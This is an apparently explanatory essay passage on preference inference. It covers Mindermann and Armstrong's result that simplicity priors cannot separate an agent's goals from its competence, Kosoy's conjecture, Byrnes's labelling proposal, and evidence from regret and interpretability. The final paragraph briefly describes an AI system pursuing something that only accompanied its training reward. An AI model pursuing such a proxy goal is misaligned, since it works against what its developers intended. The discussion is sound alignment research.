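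| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well but mishandles Fridays | Staples | Wants staples and usually succeeds |
| The same planner with its sign reversed | Minus staples | Hates staples and usually fails to avoid them |
| Ignores the reward and follows the routine | Always 0 | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the routine, otherwise 0 | Wants the routine and is perfectly competent |
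| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the routine, otherwise 0 | Hates the routine and always does it anyway |

Watching the machine in new environments can't settle the matter the way it could for the rational robot, because we can write a pair of each kind for any longer record of behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy someone follows to help the agent, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

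### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the intended pair, the one that matches our judgements about the agent, is no simpler than the strange ones. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so a program slightly longer than 10,000 bits can generate the policy. A few more lines of code can then produce any of the last three pairs in the table from the policy. If the extra code adds 50 bits in total, each of those pairs takes at most 10,050 bits. The exact number of extra bits depends on the programming language.

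This step doesn't show that the prior disfavours the intended pair. If that pair were the simplest, a prior that halves with every bit would favour it by 2^50 to 1 over a pair 50 bits longer. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument therefore also requires the intended pair to be considerably more complex than the policy, which they state as a conjecture. One of their arguments for it uses anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair would have to specify how strong this bias is in every situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

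A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the policy is complex too, since it already includes everything people do under the influence of anchoring, so the intended pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. The critic noted that we could describe the history of the universe by putting every event into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing, yet we don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. Armstrong answered that the intended pair also contains a judgement about which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract this from the policy. His answer makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because a simple way might still exist.

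The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. The first two pairs in the table differ only by two minus signs, so they are almost equally complex, and which is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising. We can exclude the second pair by assuming that agents usually do better than chance at their own goals, but this is an assumption about competence.

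Measuring simplicity by computing time as well as program length does not separate goals from competence either. If a reward function rewards actions that belong to the agent's routine, a planner would normally find the best action by checking each one against the routine, which is slow. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a planner that detects this kind of reward function and runs the routine once instead. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the most extreme pairs, but it still allows a pair in which the planner ignores the reward in some situations and the reward function rewards the routine in the others.

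### Kosoy's conjecture

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence uses simplicity differently, and an agent scores almost nothing on it for a reward that merely copies the agent's routine. The measure can also distinguish a goal from its opposite. A chess grandmaster's play can't score highly for the goal of losing, because many short programs lose at least as often.

Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. In her formal version, given a goal U, some beliefs and a small tolerance ε, there should be a score g with the following property. If a policy scores at least g for U and those beliefs, and also for a second goal and set of beliefs, then any optimal policy for the second pair comes within ε of the best achievable expected value of U. This does not identify U exactly. When a commenter pointed out that different utility functions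 can share an optimal policy, Kosoy replied that the aim was to find behaviour that serves the unknown goal.

She later wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work. She did not explain why, but versatile agents seem to be a problem for it. Suppose an agent proves ever harder theorems in both algebra and geometry. It could score very highly for either goal, yet an optimal policy for geometry might never prove a theorem in algebra. Comparing only the goals that give an agent its highest score might fix this, since matching the agent in both subjects probably takes a longer program than matching it in one.

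The conjecture replaces the assumption of rationality with the assumption that the agent's goal and beliefs are simple compared with the skill needed to act on them. This may be reasonable for a chess program, but less clearly so for people, whose values may be very complex. The conjecture also does not help with agents that have low scores. A proof for some class of agents would support it, while a skilled policy for which two conflicting goals score equally high would count against it.

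### Evidence beyond behaviour

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the theorem mainly shows that the model is wrong for humans. In his view, people do not pursue a utility function, so he would not expect there to be a single best way to fit them to that model. He suggests first building a model that predicts what people do, then using labelled examples to teach it the word "want". He compares this to a new factory worker learning what a colleague means by "flooping" by noticing that a machine described this way usually makes a certain noise or has a loose belt.

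The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the labels bring in human judgements about what people want. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, and believe that people must share some of them because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. One could test Byrnes's proposal by checking whether people who independently label new cases give the same answers. Their answers will sometimes differ. In a study of Allais's choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Labels from human life may also be a poor guide to a machine that makes staples.

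Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* considers using people's feelings and expressions of regret as evidence to narrow down the possible pairs of goals and competence. If someone regrets eating a cake, the observer might count the cake as a mistake instead of a preference. This assumes that the regret is genuine and reflects what the person wants. An observer could check whether people choose differently given a second chance, although someone with a persistent bias might keep making the same choice and regretting it.

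Examining an agent's internal workings can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only with an unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice does not fold. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. If we could read her program, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when those chances are high or low.

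This works only if we interpret the program correctly. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a brain has no labelled variables. An engineer could test the interpretation of a program by changing the cards and checking whether the variable and the decision change as expected. Letting Alice see Bob's cards would also help, since she should then fold a losing hand if she wants money and stay in if she wants to please him. But as Mindermann and Armstrong note, we already rely on normative assumptions when we interpret what people do in other circumstances.

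Knowing where an agent came from can also give us a prior over its goals. One approach explains human biases as a good use of limited thinking power in the environments where people evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this would require people to be aiming roughly at reproductive success, which they are not. The developers of an AI system know what they rewarded in training, but the system may have learned to pursue something that only accompanied the reward. They can test this by separating the two in a new situation. If the system then pursues what used to accompany the reward, that may be its goal, or its goal may still be the reward and it may be wrong about where the reward is. Telling it where the reward is now, and checking that it has understood, would help to distinguish these explanations.
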